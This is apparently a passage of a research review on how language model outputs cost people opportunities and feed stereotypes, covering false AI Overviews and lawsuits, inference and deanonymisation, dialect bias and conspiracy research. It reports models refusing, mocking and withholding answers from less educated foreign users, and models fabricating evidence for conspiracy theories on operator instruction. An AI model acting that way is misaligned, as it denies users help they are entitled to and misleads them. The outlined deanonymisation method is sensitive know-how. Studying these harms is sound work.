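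*TRAP*, proposed by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, is meant to avoid this trade-off. They split the data in two and train a reference model on one half. They then train the main model on the other half, with a penalty whenever it gives a word much more probability than the reference model does. Both halves contain the general patterns, so the main model can learn those without a penalty, but it is penalised for memorising a phone number that appears only in its own half. In their tests, this brought memorisation close to the level of a model that had never seen the data, with little loss of performance. It should harm small groups less than differential privacy does, but perhaps not by much if a disease is so rare that all three patients in the data end up in the same half.

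Unlearning removes data from a model after training, when a leak or a request makes this necessary. Wei and colleagues found that Langevin unlearning gave the best balance between privacy and performance, while gradient ascent was unstable and sometimes badly damaged the model. They recommend testing unlearning on random records, altered records and genuinely rare records, and reporting the worst result.

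Even a perfect removal method would help only the people whose data the developer tries to remove. To request removal, a person has to know that a model learned from their data and that they have a right to object, and they have to be willing to write to the company. Undocumented migrants, for whom a leak can be especially dangerous, may also be the least willing to send a company a letter with their address on it.

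## How personal information in generated text costs people opportunities

A person loses nothing from a chatbot's statement about them until somebody acts on it. An employer might reject an applicant, a venue might drop a performer, or a fraudster might use a date of birth to open a bank account. Researchers know much more about the statements than about what readers do with them. The clearest documented loss so far is a Canadian fiddler's cancelled concert, which resulted from a false accusation rather than the misuse of private data, the example Sheng and colleagues had given.

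### Where a personal statement comes from

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot about an applicant called Maria Lopez, and the answer is that she has had trouble paying her rent. The statement could have come about in four ways:

1. **Memorised data:** Lopez once wrote about her rent on a forum, and the model learned the post in training.
2. **Looked-up data:** The chatbot searched the web when the landlord asked, and found a court notice about her.
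3. **Inferred data:** The landlord pasted in her emails, and the model guessed from how she writes about money.
4. **False data:** The model made it up, or the court notice is about a different Maria Lopez.

The landlord usually can't tell which of these happened, and Lopez loses the flat in every case. But her options depend on the cause. If the model memorised the post, only the developer can remove it from the model. If the chatbot found a court notice, she can ask the website to take it down. If the model guessed, there is no record to delete. And if the notice is about another woman, it is accurate, so the website has no reason to remove it.

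### True data, memorised or looked up

No published case seems to trace a lost job, home or contract to personal data that a language model memorised. Carlini and colleagues documented the risk by recovering real phone numbers and addresses from GPT-2, but they didn't look for anyone who had been harmed.

This is weak evidence that such losses don't happen, because they would be very hard to trace. Someone would have to show that the statement came from the model's training rather than a live search, that the employer or fraudster got it from the model rather than the original web page, and that they would have acted differently without it. Applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, let alone which software the employer used.

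The same gap exists for true data that a chatbot looks up, but there is good evidence from outside AI about how employers use such information. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City. Among employers that asked about criminal records, applicants without a record were 63% more likely to get a callback than otherwise similar applicants with one.

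Many American states and cities have stopped employers from asking this question on the application form. A chatbot that searches the web could undo much of this protection, because employers can ask it instead. They can already look for the answer with a search engine, but that takes more effort, and they have to read the articles themselves.

Agan and Starr also found that white applicants to the affected employers got 7% more calls than similar Black applicants before the bans, and 43% more afterwards. Employers who could no longer see individual records apparently used race to guess who had one. This complicates the case for privacy, because a leak of true personal information may take opportunities from people with convictions while protecting others in the same racial group from a stereotype. An average over the whole group would hide both effects.

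### What identity theft shows about tracing losses

Identity theft is the nearest comparison for leaked data, and it includes every step of the chain Sheng and colleagues had in mind. A fraudster takes out a loan in someone's name and never repays it. A bank or landlord then sees the debt on the victim's credit record and turns the victim away.

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (2023), in *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021*, estimated that 23.9 million people, or 9% of US residents aged 16 or over, were victims of identity theft within a year and lost $16.4 billion. Most cases involved the misuse of an existing account, such as a credit card. That can be expensive and unpleasant, but it is less likely to make someone lose a home than a loan taken out in their name without their knowledge.

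Even in this well-studied field, it is hard to match a victim to a leak, because many companies hold the same details and several may have lost them. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) avoided this problem by comparing US states, which had passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell people when their data had leaked. They compared the change in identity theft after each law with the trend in other states, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%.

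A similar study of language models would need some people or places to have been exposed to a model that leaks personal information and others not, which is difficult when a chatbot launches almost everywhere at once. The comparison is also limited because taking out a loan in another person's name generally requires an identity number or account details, while the personal details that researchers have extracted from models are mostly names, addresses and phone numbers. These are more useful for writing a convincing message to the victim than for impersonating them at a bank.

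### Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert

Ashley MacIsaac is an award-winning fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* reports that MacIsaac had offered to headline a concert on 19 December 2025 in the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. The concert was to support the community in its rights dispute with the provincial government.

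Before the concert, the organisers came across an AI Overview about Ashley MacIsaac, a summary that Google's language model writes from web pages and that Google displays above the ordinary links. According to MacIsaac in The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), the overview wrongly listed convictions for several crimes, including sexual assault and internet luring, and included him on the national sex offender registry. The First Nation confronted him with the overview and cancelled the concert. In Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*, MacIsaac recalls the chief giving his "past criminal convictions" as the reason.

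The evidence is much better for some links in this chain than for others:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google's overview called MacIsaac a sex offender | His account, and the First Nation's apology for relying on an AI-assisted search | Well supported, though no court ruled on it |
| The convictions belonged to a man with the same surname | His account; the First Nation also called it mistaken identity | Likely |
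| The First Nation cancelled because of the false information | Its own public apology | Established |
| MacIsaac lost income | The apology mentions harm to his livelihood, but the news reports give no fee | Amount unknown |
| Google is liable for a defective design | His statement of claim | Alleged and never tested |

The link between the text and the decision is unusually well established because the First Nation publicly admitted that it had relied on incorrect information from an AI-assisted search. Very few employers or landlords would make such an embarrassing admission, and without it this case would have looked like an ordinary change of plans.

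The size of the loss is much less clear. MacIsaac played in Truro, also in Nova Scotia, two days after the cancelled date, and the reports mention no other cancellations. He told The Canadian Press, in an interview published on the website of the broadcaster CKOM, that he had feared for his safety on stage and didn't know how long the label would follow him. He lost at least one concert, but the reports would not include a promoter who saw the overview and booked somebody else.

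The concert was cancelled because Google's software treated two men as one person and the organisers made the mistake of trusting the result. Someone who had opened the original articles would probably have noticed that the convicted man had a different first name or lived somewhere else. The overview left out the details that didn't match, which made the error harder to spot.

In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million. According to the report on CKOM's website, he claimed that Google knew or should have known that the overviews could contain untrue information, and that it had never apologised. In December, however, he had told The Canadian Press that Google had apologised. In a more general statement that month, Google Canada said that when its summaries misinterpret web content, it uses the mistakes to improve the system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1316*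 records that Google later amended the search results.

The lawsuit ended without settling any of this. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that a notice ending the case was filed on 29 July, with no reason given. MacIsaac may have reached a private agreement, run out of money or changed his mind. When the story broke, he said he would go to court if a lawyer took the case for free. The withdrawal doesn't suggest that the accusation was true or that the concert went ahead, and the evidence for the cancellation did not depend on the lawsuit.

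Whether this was a vulnerability impact depends on whether the term covers individuals or only groups. The overview confused MacIsaac with another man, which made him more vulnerable to anyone who might book him, and he lost a concert when one of them acted on it. Nothing in the reports suggests that fiddlers or people from Cape Breton became more vulnerable too.

### Two publishers in Munich

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, examined the same kind of mistake in more detail. The case was about a publishing house with an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and one of its subsidiaries. When somebody typed the shop's name into Google in January 2026, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". The resulting AI Overview began with "Yes", described subscription traps and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

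The overview had mixed up the publishers with unrelated companies. One of its main sources was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers. They complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February, and Google replied that it couldn't process the email and pointed them to an online form. A search eight days later still returned much the same accusations. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company, which shows that Google's software could produce a correct answer.

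On 28 May the court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts had treated search engines mainly as intermediaries, which have to act only once they learn of an obvious violation. The Munich court decided that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, because it has its own wording and structure and, in this case, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

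The court also recognised that the publishers would otherwise have had little protection. They couldn't sue the websites, which had never accused them of anything. MacIsaac would have had the same problem with the articles about his namesake, assuming they were accurate. When a model combines true pages into a false statement, only the company that runs the model can correct the statement.

Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that the overview made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone checked the links. The cancelled concert in Nova Scotia supports the court's view, although we can't tell from one group of organisers how most readers behave.

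The publishers did not have to show that they had lost customers, only that the accusation was likely to do serious damage to their business. A lost sale would have been difficult to prove, because the shop also had genuine bad reviews about its deliveries and customer service, which could have put people off. European data protection law didn't apply because the publishers are companies. The case is a good precedent on who is responsible for a false summary, but it is not evidence that anyone lost an opportunity.

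The ruling isn't final. Google called the errors specific and narrow and planned to appeal, as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Such a claim also requires a false statement. PPC Land describes an earlier case in which a Frankfurt court accepted that a wrong AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed the claim because the overview wasn't false.

### Robby Starbuck's case against Google

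Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. The suit lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly produced between August and October that year. They included accusations of rape and claims that he had a criminal conviction for violating a restraining order and had shot a man in the leg. Google has not argued that any of these are true. Starbuck also claims that the tools invented sources for the statements, which would mean they fabricated the allegations rather than confused him with someone of the same name.

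On 24 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Adams (2026) explains that a court at this stage must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win. The case can now proceed to discovery, in which both sides must hand over evidence, but Starbuck may still lose.

The ruling settles little, including how many people read the false statements. Starbuck alleges that they reached 2,843,917 people, a figure he got from Google's AI. Google objected that he can't claim the AI habitually generates falsehoods and then rely on its count. The judge let the figure stand for now. It is close to worthless as evidence because chatbots readily make up precise numbers. Google's own records would be a far better source.

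Starbuck's more believable evidence is that two people approached him in 2025 after reading such statements. One asked whether the assault allegations were real, and the other believed he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The judge's opinion doesn't name either person or describe any decision they made about him.

Google argued that Starbuck hadn't shown how his reputation had suffered. The judge found that emotional distress was enough at this stage, and did not rely on any lost job or contract. Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family. He has received death threats, but he is a well-known political campaigner, and the threats may have had nothing to do with Google.

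Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar false claim and dropped the case. His lawyers would probably have to prove much more against Google at trial. Because he is a public figure, he must show that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. His strongest argument may be that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the AI produced any of the 22 statements.

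Lawsuits are therefore a poor way to count lost opportunities. The Munich court could act without a proven loss, the Delaware judge accepted distress as harm, and MacIsaac withdrew the one case with a clear loss. Lawsuits are also a biased sample, because a musician with a national reputation, a publishing house and a political campaigner can all attract attention or pay lawyers. A cleaner whose job application fails because a chatbot confused her with a thief would probably never find out why.

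### What a model can infer from someone's writing

People can reveal personal details without stating them. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed how well language models infer these details. In one example, a person complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", an unusual way of turning across traffic that is strongly associated with Melbourne. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived there.

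Researchers tested models on posts from 520 real Reddit users, asking them to infer details such as location, age, sex and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The correct answers came from human labellers who had read the same posts, so the score mostly shows how often the model agreed with careful readers, not whether those readers were right about the users. The model cost about a hundredth as much as the human labellers. A stalker could already work out these details about one person by hand, but the lower cost means an insurer could now do it for every customer.

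By 2026 researchers had moved from guessing people's attributes to identifying them by name. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues built a system that matches anonymous accounts to other profiles in three steps (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026). First, a language model extracts identifying details from a person's posts, such as their profession, city and hobbies. The system then searches a database for profiles whose text has a similar meaning. Finally, a model compares the best candidates and decides whether any of them belongs to the same person.

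In the best result, the system correctly matched 68% of the accounts, and 90% of the matches it made were correct. The best older method found almost nobody at that level of accuracy. For 1,000 anonymous accounts, this would mean 680 correct matches and about 76 wrong ones. The people correctly matched would lose their anonymity, and the wrong matches would attribute posts to people who didn't write them, just as another man's convictions were attributed to MacIsaac.

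These figures may not apply to people who are trying hard to hide. The researchers needed to know the correct matches, so one of their datasets used people whose Hacker News profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. Someone who links the two publicly is probably less careful than a dissident or a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband. A real search might also involve millions of candidates, and more of them would have similar details.

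Neither study documents anyone losing an opportunity, and the researchers didn't send their results to employers or landlords. But an employer who correctly inferred that an applicant was pregnant could illegally reject her. An incorrect guess could have the same effect, and the applicant would struggle to correct it if the employer never mentioned it.

### Dialect and job suggestions

A model can also treat people differently because of how they write, even when it reveals nothing about them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They compared texts in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", with versions in standardised American English, and asked language models what kind of job the writer would have.

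The models tended to match the African American English texts with less prestigious jobs, often ones that don't require a degree. In hypothetical murder trials, they chose a death sentence for 27.7% of the defendants who spoke African American English and 22.8% of those who spoke standardised English. The prompts never mentioned race. Training on human ratings made the models more positive when somebody asked them directly about Black people, but did not remove the bias against the dialect.

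If an employer used such a model to sort applicants, the model would cause a direct allocational harm by giving worse opportunities to speakers of one dialect. This could happen without anyone learning a secret about them, deceiving them or believing a false story. In the earlier mediator model, this harm belongs to the direct effect $c$, and the indirect effect $ab$, which passes through susceptibility, could be zero.

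The remedy depends on this distinction. If the model guessed that an applicant was Black and the employer rejected the applicant because of that guess, hiding the guess would help. With the bias that Hofmann and colleagues found, there may be no guess to hide. The employer would see only a list of suitable jobs, so it would have to test whether the list changes with the dialect.

The experiment shows that several models, up to GPT-4, would discriminate if people used them this way, though it involved no real applicants or defendants. It doesn't show how many employers have done so, or whether the newest models behave the same.

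### When one person's loss becomes a group's

MacIsaac's loss would be part of a group's loss if people like him were more likely to suffer it. A simple way to see what "more likely" could involve is to write the expected loss for a member of a group $g$ as

$$E_g = p_g \times a_g \times \ell_g$$

where $p_g$ is the chance that a model produces a damaging statement about the person, $a_g$ is the chance that somebody acts on it, and $\ell_g$ is how much the person then loses.

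For people with common names, the main concern is $p_g$. Suppose news articles have reported serious convictions for one adult in 1,000. If someone shares a name with $n$ other adults, the chance that at least one of them has such a conviction is $1 - 0.999^n$. This is about 1% with 10 namesakes and 63% with 1,000.

This could easily affect some ethnic groups more than others. In 2021 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that background checks that match people by name alone were likely to produce more mistakes for Hispanic, Asian and Black people, because surnames vary less in these groups. The same could be true of AI summaries, but nobody seems to have measured it. The risk also may not rise steadily with the number of namesakes, because a reader who sees an accusation against someone with a very common name may suspect a mix-up. MacIsaac, by contrast, has a fairly unusual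 surname, and his fame didn't protect him.

People are more likely to act on a generated statement about someone who has a criminal record. The 63% difference in Agan and Starr's study shows how strongly some employers react to a conviction. A chatbot that mentioned everyone's past equally often would therefore hurt people with records far more than people whose past contains nothing an employer objects to. Ethnic minorities would bear more of this harm in countries where the police and courts treat them more harshly.

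The loss matters most for people who depend on anonymity, such as the writers on a forum for abused women. A woman whose former partner finds her through the forum may have to move house and leave her job. Some of these women might also stop posting once they hear that software can identify them, and so lose the forum's advice and company even if no model ever generates text about them.

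## How generated falsehoods feed stereotypes

Google's overview blamed Ashley MacIsaac for another man's crimes. A language model can also produce falsehoods about millions of people, such as the claim that Jews invented the Holocaust. Sheng and colleagues worried that people would act on such falsehoods and that this would lead to stereotyping. There is now strong evidence that a conversation with a language model can strengthen or weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. There is much weaker evidence that these changes in belief affect how people treat a social group.

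### Conspiracy theories in GPT-2

Sheng and colleagues cited as their example *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021), in which Levy, Saxon and Wang studied GPT-2. They started with 257 Wikipedia pages on conspiracy topics, asked ten online workers about each topic, and kept the 17 topics about which at least six workers had heard a conspiracy theory. These included the Moon landing, the Holocaust, climate change and the death of Marilyn Monroe. They then gave GPT-2 a neutral opening for each topic, such as "The Earth is", and generated 20 continuations of each, 340 in all.

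Other workers judged whether each continuation presented a known conspiracy theory as true. "The Earth is flat" counted, but a sentence that called the flat Earth a conspiracy theory did not. At the default temperature of 1, nearly 10% of the continuations from the largest model tested affirmed a conspiracy theory. The rate was about half that for the medium model and little more than 1% for the smallest.

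Lowering the temperature generally made GPT-2 write more conspiracy theories, so for some topics a conspiracy theory must have been among the most likely things for it to write. This was true of UFOs, 9/11, the Holocaust, the flat Earth, the Illuminati and the Moon landing. The share of conspiracy theories fell slightly when the model always chose the most likely word, but with that setting it writes the same text every time from the same prompt, so this result is presumably based on 17 different texts rather than 340.

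Levy and colleagues call a generated conspiracy theory memorised if its exact words are in the training data, generalised if it puts an idea from the training data into new words, and hallucinated if it is false and doesn't match any existing theory about the topic. They had no access to GPT-2's training data, so they counted memorised and generalised text together. As a rough check, they had GPT-2 generate thousands of conspiracy theories on any topic and searched Google for each one. At low temperatures, the theories to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability also most resembled the search results. This relationship was much weaker at temperature 1, probably because more of the theories were hallucinated.

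A reader who looks up a generated theory will find websites and communities devoted to it if it already existed, but probably nothing if the model hallucinated it. Levy and colleagues imagine a user who asks for a story about the Holocaust, gets one that denies it happened, searches for the claims out of curiosity and ends up believing them.

Their study didn't test the generated text on readers, so it can't show how often this happens. The 10% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose topics that already had well-known conspiracy theories. Most of these theories accuse governments or secret societies, and only the Holocaust topic is mainly about an ethnic minority, so the study is weak evidence that GPT-2's falsehoods would lead to stereotyping.

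### How newer chatbots answer

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that a casually curious person might ask about nine conspiracy theories. In November 2024, they put these questions to seven versions of five commercial chatbots: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok. Some questions were neutral, and others took the theory for granted, such as one asking why the CIA killed President Kennedy.

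The chatbots usually identified the theory as a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. They did so slightly more often when the question was worded as if the theory were true (78%) than when it was neutral (73%). Perplexity was the most consistent. Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, especially on political topics. Grok's "Fun Mode" often gave true and false accounts equal weight, and in one case it directed the user to websites claiming that 9/11 was an inside job.

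Two of the nine theories were openly about ethnic groups. One claims there is a global plot to replace white people, and the other that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The chatbots expressed disapproval of these two most often and regularly countered them with facts, though they pointed to reliable sources less often. They were much more permissive about Kennedy's assassination, and some recommended books and documentaries by conspiracy theorists. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies design their guardrails selectively, with particular concern about appearing racist.

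The chatbots responded most firmly to the conspiracy theories most likely to harm an ethnic group, which is fairly good news for anyone worried about stereotypes. FitzGerald and colleagues still see a danger in the answers about Kennedy, because people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others. But a general distrust of officials could explain why someone believes several theories, so the correlation doesn't show that a chat about Kennedy leads anyone to a racist one. A more direct problem is that guardrails can fail. In May 2025, Grok brought up a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions.

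The audit covered single answers in English from models that companies have since replaced. It also tested only what chatbots do by default. The business that runs a chatbot can give it hidden instructions, and a model that normally rebuts a conspiracy theory may promote it when told to. In one study, Costello and colleagues instructed four newer models to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence.

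| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False share of its claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, while the other three models followed the instruction. A user whose chatbot has a dishonest operator can't count on the model to object, though this doesn't mean that those three spread conspiracy theories in everyday use.

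### Who gets the wrong answers

Language models may give some groups of users more wrong answers than others. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by giving GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies differed in education, English proficiency and country of origin. The questions were 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

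On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers than with no user biography. The differences were smaller on SciQ, where GPT-4's was not statistically significant for less educated users. Accuracy dropped most for non-native speakers with little education.

Country of origin made less difference on its own. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians on both tests, but it did better for the two Chinese users than when it was given no biography. The results for GPT-4 and Llama differed little between countries.

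The refusal results are more dramatic but come from one model. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% without a biography. GPT-4 refused these users 0.03% of the time and Llama 1.83%, both slightly less often than without a biography. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, some of it in imitation broken English. The other models produced almost none.

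With less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude avoided subjects including women's health, Judaism and the 9/11 attacks. Although a refusal isn't itself a falsehood, it can leave one uncorrected. A user who asks a chatbot about the false claim that Jews were behind 9/11 needs a correction, and these users were the least likely to get one.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect sycophancy is part of the cause, because raters who know little about a subject may reward wrong answers they already believe. They did not test this explanation.

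The researchers had a language model write many of the biographies, and they acknowledge that these are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. Few people give such a biography before asking a science question, although a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have similar information about them. All the questions were in English, and the three models are now old.

Newer studies agree only in part. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two open-weight models complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and collected more than 24,000 responses. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black. When the user instead wrote in African American English without mentioning race, they almost never refused, and their responses were slightly closer to the reference text from Wikipedia. Those responses were also more negative, particularly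 about politics and religion.

So the same person could get a refusal or a blunter answer depending on how the prompt indicated their identity. But the researchers represented African American English with a single sentence that began "Yo, I'ma need some help", and the models may have been responding to its casual tone rather than the dialect.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests for help with writing in Chinese, had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency, and gave a sample to 34 open-weight models. Spelling mistakes in a request hardly affected the answer, while poor organisation and a limited vocabulary made it slightly worse. Each extra point on the four-point scale for organisation or vocabulary raised the quality of the answer by between 0.04 and 0.14 points out of five. These scores measure the overall quality of the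 answer, not whether it was true.

Bias can also favour disadvantaged groups. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), a study of drug-safety predictions, found that a medical version of Llama was more accurate for people with less education or unstable housing than for people with postgraduate degrees.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites research in which models trained mostly on English made more errors in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. In another study it cites, models did well on questions about everyday life in the United States but much worse on questions in Amharic about Ethiopian culture. People who use a language with little training data therefore probably receive more falsehoods, but the evidence is mixed for people who write in imperfect or non-standard English.

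### When people act on a falsehood and others blame them

A group that receives more falsehoods could become stereotyped if its members act on them and others notice. In an earlier example, a chatbot wrongly tells immigrants that they don't have to file a tax return. Suppose 5% of immigrants and 5% of other people would fail to file without the chatbot. It misleads another 10% of immigrants but only 5% of other people, and half of the people it misleads don't file. About 10% of immigrants and 7.5% of other people then fail to file.

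A tax official would see a real difference between the groups, but the records would not show that a chatbot had caused it. This kind of stereotype is hard to argue against because the numbers are correct, even though the official is wrong about the reason for them.

Something similar has happened without AI. In 2017 measles spread through Minnesota, mostly among unvaccinated Somali American children. Anti-vaccine activists had spent years telling Somali parents that the vaccine causes autism. Parents who believed them refused the vaccine to protect their children, but an outsider who knew only about the refusals could easily have concluded that Somali parents were careless.

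Most wrong answers wouldn't feed a stereotype. A wrong answer to a science question rarely changes how anyone behaves, and people who believe different falsehoods make different mistakes. For a stereotype to form, many members of one group would have to visibly make the same mistake. A chatbot might cause this more easily than a rumour, because the same model can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks in Amharic.

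No published study seems to have followed these steps with generated text. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted the wrong answers but did not measure how those answers affected real users.

### When people believe a falsehood about a group

A group can also suffer because of what other people read about it, as in the earlier example of landlords who hear that immigrants don't pay their rent. This harm occurs only if generated material changes what readers believe about the group.

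Two experiments come close to testing whether false generated text feeds stereotypes, but one used pictures and the other wasn't about a social group. In a study published in 2025, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed people AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of them white men. Afterwards, the viewers were more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager. In a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. The people who used the assistant shifted towards its side, both in their writing and in a survey afterwards.

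Research on conspiracy theories is more relevant, because many of them accuse a group of wrongdoing. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, describes a British experiment by Daniel Jolley and colleagues in which 57 people learned of a theory that Jews had stayed away from work on 9/11. This increased their prejudice against Jews. Jolley and colleagues also found that reading conspiracy theories about Jews made people less willing to vote for a Jewish candidate, which would mean lost opportunities for Jewish candidates if it carried over to real elections. These experiments were small and used material written by people, but there is no obvious reason the same words would be less harmful if a machine had written them.

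Rabb and colleagues instead tried to remove such beliefs, with support from the Anti-Defamation League. They recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Some discussed their theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was told to argue against it. A second group discussed working from home with the model, and a third only read a notice that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debunking conversation reduced belief by 13 points more than the conversation about working from home, and by 9 points more than the notice.

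On average, the debunking conversation had no significant effect on how favourably participants saw Jews. But among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, it raised ratings by about 7 points compared with the conversation about working from home, and by 6 compared with the notice. Participants given the notice also learned that the researchers disapproved of their belief, so if people had only been trying to look less prejudiced, the notice should have raised ratings too.

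If correcting a falsehood makes hostile people less hostile, the falsehood was probably causing some of the hostility. Rabb and colleagues draw this conclusion, and it fits Jolley's results. It isn't certain, because a patient conversation about Jews may have improved attitudes for reasons unrelated to the theory. The improvement in attitudes may also be temporary. About a month later, the people who had discussed their theory still believed it less, but the difference in attitudes among those who had started out hostile was no longer significant in a simple comparison of the groups.

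Nearly four in five of these people, who all endorsed an antisemitic theory, had initially rated Jews at 50 or higher. Many people evidently believe something terrible about a group without reporting any dislike of it. A chatbot that spread such a theory might therefore convince many people of it while making far fewer of them dislike Jews.

### Southport

The riots in England in summer 2024 show how quickly a falsehood about one person can turn into violence against a group. On 29 July a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport. The press couldn't name him at first because of his age. Social media users shared an invented, Muslim-sounding name and the claim that he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. In fact he was born in Cardiff. The next evening rioters attacked a mosque in Southport, and riots spread to other towns. In Rotherham, a crowd tried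 to set fire to a hotel that housed asylum seekers.

The falsehood about the attacker's identity put Muslims and asylum seekers in danger, although they had nothing to do with the murders. It did not depend on a language model, since people can invent a name in seconds, and it spread through social media.

The falsehood was not the only cause of the riots either. The police said early on that the suspect was born in Cardiff, and a judge allowed the press to name him on 1 August. Some of the worst violence, including the attack in Rotherham, came the following weekend. Many of the rioters were probably already so hostile to immigrants that the correction made no difference to them. In the terms used earlier, their hostility was a moderator, because it made the same rumour much more dangerous.

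Language models would therefore add little to the rumours that follow an attack like this. Their answers to people who ask whether a rumour is true could matter more. A chatbot would give the false name some authority by confirming it, but might calm a few people down by correcting it.

### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

There is good evidence that such corrections work. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against those reasons in a short conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that people hold conspiracy theories for emotional or social reasons and that evidence rarely changes their minds.

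Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises a warning that the journal *Science* later published about the study. The researchers had not screened participants exactly as the article described, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses included 2,044 people and still showed a reduction of about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments.

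The same researchers repeated the experiment with new participants in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). Participants' belief in their theory fell by 14.6 points out of 100 after a debunking conversation, compared with 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Of the people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% now leaned against it. A single tailored message from the AI reduced belief almost as much as a whole conversation.

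To find out why the conversations work, they ran another experiment and changed one feature at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 points |
| The AI had to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 points |
| The AI kept its messages short | 13.8 points |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Participants thought they were in a debate | 11.9 points |
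| The AI could not use evidence or reasoned arguments | 3.8 points |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about six points, so the other changes may also have mattered a little. The conversations worked somewhat better on people who trusted AI, but they also worked on people who didn't trust it much, and even on people whose friends and family mostly shared the belief. That last result is encouraging for correcting falsehoods about ethnic groups, which people often pick up from those around them.

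Most of this research comes from one circle of collaborators, so independent results are especially valuable. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce these beliefs even though people know they are talking to an AI. This fits with *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), where the conversations worked even when people thought the AI was human. The arguments themselves seem to persuade people, whoever they think is making them.

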